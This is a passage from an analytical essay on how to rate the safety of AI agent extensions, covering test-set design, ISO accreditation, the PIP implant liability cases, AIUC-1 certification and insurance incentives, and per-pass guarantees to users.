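| 50 | ±11 points |
| 250 | ±5 points |
| 1,000 | ±2.5 points |

If 1 extension in 300 is malicious, a random sample would need about 75,000 extensions to include 250 malicious ones, which is more than ClawHub's catalogue held in May 2026. The tester would have to use malicious extensions that marketplaces had removed, and write new ones. Somebody already caught the removed ones, so a test made only of those would be too easy. The tester should report error rates separately for the two kinds.

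For harmless extensions, the tester should take a random sample from the marketplace, not just popular ones, and have people read every one.

Agreeing on how to label the extensions may be harder than collecting them. Yang and colleagues re-examined 157 "malicious" labels and upheld only 95. If the other 62 extensions were harmless, a perfect scanner would have had a sensitivity of only 61% on the original labels, while one that flagged everything would have had 100%.

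Reviewers would disagree less if they labelled each kind of claim separately. They may argue over whether a skill that copies meeting notes is "unsafe", but they can probably agree that it contains no malware, has access to private data and discloses this access. Each rater would then get error rates only for the claims it makes with its badge.

Two reviewers should label each extension separately, with a third reviewing disputes. The tester could publish each rater's error rates on the clear cases and, alongside them, how the rater handled the disputed ones. If each label takes an hour and reviewers earn $50 an hour, labeling 500 extensions twice would cost $50,000. The tester would need to replace much of the test set regularly, because raters could tune their scanners to it and old cases might be in the training data of new language models.

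Raters should be able to contest the label on a test case, but only after the tester has retired that case. Otherwise each complaint would reveal part of the hidden test set.

### What accreditation checks

Accreditation is a formal check that a laboratory or certifier is competent. An accreditation body, usually recognised by a government, sends assessors to examine the laboratory's or certifier's staff, records and methods. Two international standards are most relevant to raters of extensions.

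ISO/IEC 17025 requires testing laboratories to show that their staff are competent, that their methods suit their purpose and that they manage threats to their impartiality. They must also monitor whether their results are valid. ISO/IEC 17065 applies to organisations that certify products. They must have a process for complaints and appeals, can't act as consultants on the products they certify, and can't let the person who evaluated a product decide whether to certify it.

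Most of these accreditation requirements concern procedure. An assessor can confirm that a rater keeps its scan records and follows its written method without finding out whether the method catches malicious skills. Checking procedure is still reasonable, because assessors can't repeat thousands of tests, and a laboratory without proper records can't find its own mistakes.

One requirement in ISO/IEC 17025 comes closer to checking whether results are correct. Where suitable comparisons exist, laboratories must compare their results with those of other laboratories, often through "proficiency tests" in which each one measures the same samples. A public accuracy test could serve as a proficiency test for extension raters. Without one, an accredited rater might compare its results only with those of other raters that make the same mistakes.

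Accreditation would still have exposed some problems with today's scanners. A laboratory that replaced its main instrument would have to show that the new one worked, and changing a scanner's language model is a comparable step. Assessors would also ask how often a test gives the same result on the same sample, and this repeatability is a known weakness of SkillSpector and A.I.G.

Buyers also need to check what the accreditation covers. A company that is accredited to certify one thing may advertise this while certifying another.

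### Suing the rater: the PIP implants

Requiring raters to compensate people who relied on a careless pass would raise K in the incentive condition. The best-known test of this idea is the case of Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a French company that filled breast implants with industrial silicone instead of approved medical silicone. Surgeons implanted them in hundreds of thousands of women.

The German certifier TÜV Rheinland approved PIP's quality system, which allowed PIP to put the European CE mark on its implants. The certifier visited PIP eight times between 1998 and 2008, always with advance notice, and never inspected PIP's business records or had the implants tested. French officials discovered the fraud in 2010. PIP went bankrupt, so many women sued the certifier instead.

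| Year | Court | Decision on TÜV Rheinland |
|---|---|---|
| 2013 | Commercial court, Toulon | Liable |
| 2015 | Appeal court, Aix-en-Provence | Not liable |
| February 2017 | EU Court of Justice | No general duty to test implants, inspect records or visit unannounced |
| June 2017 | Federal Court of Justice, Germany | Not liable to the patient who sued |
| 2018 | Court of Cassation, France | The 2015 decision can't stand |
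| 2020 | Federal Court of Justice, Germany | A certifier can in principle be liable to patients |
| 2021 | Appeal court, Paris | Negligent |

The EU ruling came from the case of Elisabeth Schmitt, a German patient who sought €40,000 in compensation. The court held that a certifier had to do whatever was necessary once it had evidence that a device might not comply with the rules. Without such evidence, it had no general duty to look for fraud. Whether patients could claim damages depended on national law. Schmitt lost in Germany because there was no evidence that TÜV Rheinland had reason to suspect PIP.

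This rule gives certifiers an incentive to inspect less, because they will then find fewer reasons to investigate further. The EU has since changed its medical device law to require certifiers to make an unannounced visit at least once every five years. Raters of extensions could have a similar minimum duty, such as retesting an extension whenever a user or researcher reports a theft.

A user whose password is stolen through an agent extension would have a harder case against the rater than the PIP patients had against the implants' certifier. European law required implants to be certified in order to protect patients, but no comparable law requires a safety rating for a skill. The user normally has no contract with the rater, and the marketplace's terms often say that a pass isn't a guarantee. The user would also have to prove which extension stole the password and that a careful rater would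 have caught it. If most scanners miss a large share of bad skills, a rater can argue that it was no more careless than its rivals.

Liability can also make raters defensive. A rater might flag anything doubtful, or spend its money on paperwork to prove it followed procedure. A small scanning company could also go bankrupt, as PIP did, unless it had insurance.

### AIUC-1 and the accountants

Insurance could also be part of the rating itself. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a start-up, certifies AI agents under its own standard, AIUC-1, and sells insurance for them. Certified products include the coding tools Cursor and Lovable, according to KPMG. The certificate covers the agent, not each extension users may add, but the same arrangement could work for extensions published by large companies.

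Zeltser's *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification* says the standard has more than 50 requirements in six areas, including security, reliability and privacy. Audits are annual, with technical retests every quarter. AIUC-1 doesn't define "AI agent", so the vendor decides what to submit and which tools and data the certificate will cover. Zeltser therefore advises buyers to ask exactly which agent, tools and model versions the auditor examined.

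For AIUC-1, the vendor chooses an auditing firm to collect evidence and write the report. Schellman was the first authorised auditor, and BSI also audits companies' policies and controls. Both advertise their accreditation for ISO/IEC 42001, a different standard for how companies manage AI. AIUC itself accredits the auditors for AIUC-1.

AIUC writes the standard, runs the technical tests, issues the certificate and sells the insurance. According to the Cloud Security Alliance, its staff also help vendors find and fix gaps before certification. This makes products safer, but it means that AIUC judges the results of its own advice. ISO/IEC 17065 is meant to prevent this by separating certification from consulting.

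The accounting firm KPMG also has more than one role. It has a certified agent, and it is joining the group of security leaders who help shape the standard. AIUC co-founder Rajiv Dattani has spoken of "a broader assurance relationship" with KPMG. If KPMG later audits other vendors, it will judge them against rules that it helped write and has an interest in promoting.

In October 2026 the AICPA, the American accountants' body behind SOC 2, announced a joint certification with AIUC. The partners describe it as the first comprehensive, independent review of business risk from AI systems and agents (Bramwell, *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification*, 2026). It combines SOC 2 with AIUC-1 (The Professions Cloud, *AICPA's New AI Assurance (SOC 2 + AIUC-1)*, 2026). The service is in a pilot, and the partners expect a full launch in early 2027.

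The AICPA offers professional rules and an established system for reviewing accountants' work, but these don't remove the main conflict of interest if vendors still choose and pay their auditors. The allegations against Delve concern SOC 2 reports that accountants issued under those same rules.

### Whether an insurer is a stricter rater

AIUC's founders argue that selling insurance gives the company a reason to be strict, because it would suffer if agents it certified caused losses. In an interview with Fortune (2025), co-founder Rune Kvist compared the company's role to that of the bodies that crash-test cars independently of carmakers such as Toyota.

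AI agents have no equivalent of the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which crash-tests cars in the United States with money from car insurers. Carmakers don't pay it for ratings, so it loses no fee when a car does badly. A similar body for agents would be a laboratory that many insurers funded together and that sold nothing to vendors.

How strict an insurer is depends on who pays the claims. Suppose a vendor would pay a premium of $100,000 a year to insure an unsafe agent that would cause $200,000 in claims. An insurer that kept the whole premium and paid all the claims would lose $100,000, so it would refuse the vendor or charge more. A middleman that paid none of the claims might earn $30,000 for certification and $15,000 in commission, and lose a $10,000 bonus because of the high claims. It would still gain $35,000 by approving the agent.

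AIUC appears to be closer to the middleman. Insurance Thought Leadership's *Insurers Struggle to Price AI Liability Coverage* lists it among three "coverholders" at Lloyd's, the London insurance market. A coverholder arranges policies on behalf of insurers, who pay the claims. According to Mindgard's *AIUC-1 Explained*, AIUC's commission may depend partly on claims staying low. That would give it some financial reason to be strict, though how much depends on its contracts. It would also need to keep the insurers' trust, since it couldn't sell policies without them.

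Even an insurer that pays every claim can protect itself without protecting users. It can certify an agent but exclude the most dangerous uses from the policy, or set a low limit on what it will pay. It also doesn't pay for harm to people who never find out what happened or never make a claim.

*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) collects evidence that insurance can reduce harm, and that it can make vendors careless because someone else pays. Insurers can monitor customers, charge risky ones more, refuse coverage and fund safety research. But some have underpriced policies to win customers, or encouraged steps that avoid liability without reducing danger. Trout works for AIUC, although the company didn't fund the research.

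Trout expects insurance to improve safety less when a product harms its own customers, because vendors already risk losing those customers. That risk is smaller for extensions because users often can't tell which one harmed them, so insurance could help, especially with vendors who couldn't afford to compensate their victims. But attackers won't buy insurance, and a student who publishes a free skill probably won't either.

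An insurer has one advantage over other raters because claims can reveal whether its ratings were wrong. But this takes time. If an insurer covered 500 agents and 2% led to a claim each year, it would see only ten claims a year, probably too few to tell which of its requirements worked. Many agents also depend on the same few language models, so one flaw could produce hundreds of claims at once after years with almost none.

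Insurance policies that never mention AI may also cover much of the risk from agents. *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, an AIUC study with co-authors from Anthropic, OpenAI and several insurers, found that existing policies leave this risk largely unpriced. Insurance Business' *Insurers face hidden AI liability as agent risks multiply* lists cyber and general liability policies among them. An insurer that hasn't priced the risk has no reason to charge less for safer extensions, so a good rating won't lower the vendor's premium.

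### A guarantee for each pass

A rater could also make a simpler promise and pay users directly when it passes an extension that turns out to be malicious. With a guarantee of $100 per user and 500 users per extension, the cost would depend heavily on the rater's accuracy:

| Share of passed extensions that are malicious | Expected cost per pass |
|---|---|
| 1 in 200 | $250 |
| 1 in 1,300 | $38 |

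An accurate rater could offer the guarantee much more cheaply than an inaccurate one, so users could treat the offer as some evidence of accuracy. Users would only have to prove that they had installed a version that an independent reviewer later confirmed was malicious, not that the extension had stolen anything.

The obvious danger is fraud. An attacker could publish a malicious skill, install it from 1,000 accounts and claim $100,000. To prevent this, the rater would have to verify each claimant's identity and cap the total payment for each extension. Someone other than the rater would also have to choose who decides the claims.
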